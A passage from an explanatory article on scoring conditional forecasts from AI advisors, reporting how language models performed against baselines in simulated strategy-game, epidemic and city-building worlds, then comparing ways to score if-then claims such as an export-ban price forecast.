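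No model beat a baseline that ignored the revealed fact. The baseline scored 0.064, equivalent to being 25 percentage points off, while the models averaged 0.119, or about 34 points off. Most of the models' error came from the forecasts they started from, rather than from their conditional reasoning. The baseline used results from the other seven games, which the models never saw. A forecaster who knew the true chance before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015, better than every model.

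In the epidemic scenario, the condition was an action people take, not just information they learn. The report described a region of 5,000 people on day 20 of an outbreak and stated that 25%, 50% or 90% of them would get a vaccine the next day. The models had to predict a range of percentiles for the number of people who would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. The baseline again ignored the condition and predicted as if there were no vaccine.

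| Test | Models' average excess score | Baseline's score | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, after the revealed fact | 0.119 | 0.064 | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic, 25% vaccinated | 1.08 | 1.46 | 19 of 23 |
| Epidemic, 50% vaccinated | 0.69 | 2.46 | 23 of 23 |
| Epidemic, 90% vaccinated | 0.34 | 4.67 | 23 of 23 |

(Lower is better. The two simulations use different scales, and one model left too many epidemic questions unanswered to include.)

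All 23 models beat the baseline when Lee and colleagues combined the three levels of vaccination. This baseline was easier to beat than the one in the strategy game because it ignored the vaccine, even when the vaccine reached 90% of the population. Twenty-two of the 23 models also beat their own no-vaccine forecasts, which better shows that they used the condition. But on the version without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations, which needed only numbers printed in the report.

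The mineral claim seems closer to the strategy game, because an export ban affects the price through the reactions of other governments, mines and buyers, and no report gives equations for those reactions.

### From a simulated world to a real one

Models that forecast well in these worlds also tend to forecast well elsewhere. Their ranking correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus questions and 0.86 with another live test, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. General ability explains much of this. After Lee and colleagues controlled for it, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero.

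The researchers also looked for one specific weakness in both the strategy game and real data, and found that the models set the upper ends of their ranges too low in both. An outcome should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but at the longest horizon in the game it did so 56% of the time. When 28 models forecast historical measles outbreaks in US states, the real numbers at 20 weeks exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

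In the city-building game, the models also overestimated the chance of rare events. On 940 questions about such events, including a nuclear meltdown, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. An advisor that did the same would make unlikely scenarios look much more likely than they are.

The tests may have been too hard. The models saw only a short report, while the replays started from the full state of the game, so even a perfect reader would have missed some of the answer. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could. When they raised the setting for seven models on 200 ordinary questions from the strategy game, five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

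In other ways the tests were too easy. The simulators have fixed rules, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. A trade ministry can change its own rules, and nobody has a simulator of it to rerun. A good result in *ForecastBench-Sim* is therefore evidence of the advisor's general skill with if-then questions, but it can't show that 70% is the right probability for this mineral.

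### Forecasts as functions

An if-then claim covers only one condition. In *Scorable Functions*, Gooen proposes that forecasters submit a short computer program that gives a probability for any condition someone enters. For the mineral, the inputs might be the share of world supply lost and how many months importers' stocks will last. If the country then cuts exports by 30% instead of banning them, the "if there is a ban" claim is canceled, but the program still gives a forecast that can be scored.

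As one reader of the proposal objected, few forecasters can express their views as a program, although language models can now do much of the coding. A later commenter doubted that the programs are needed at all, since people will ask a language model directly and could rate the model itself. That seems right for AI advisors. A manager can ask one for the chance of a doubling under each of 50 supply cuts, save the dated answers, and score the answer for the cut closest to the one that occurs.

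### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends mostly on how often the condition happens and who controls it:

| Claim in the scenario | Method |
|---|---|
| "If the ministry publishes a draft, licensing follows": fairly common, outside the manager's control | Score it when the condition happens, together with many similar claims |
| "If you switch suppliers, deliveries will improve": the manager's own choice | Pay partly by results, or choose at random in a small share of cases |
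| "If exports fall, the price rises": a condition that comes in many sizes | Save forecasts for a range of cuts, or ask for a function |
| "If the country processes all its ore by 2045, the price doubles": distant | Check coherence in separate chats, and forecast nearer signposts |

Simulated worlds don't appear in the table because they test the advisor rather than the claim. They're most useful to a manager who is choosing an advisor or a developer who is training one.

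The original claim, that a ban would double the price within six months, belongs with the first row, but the manager can also check its coherence today.
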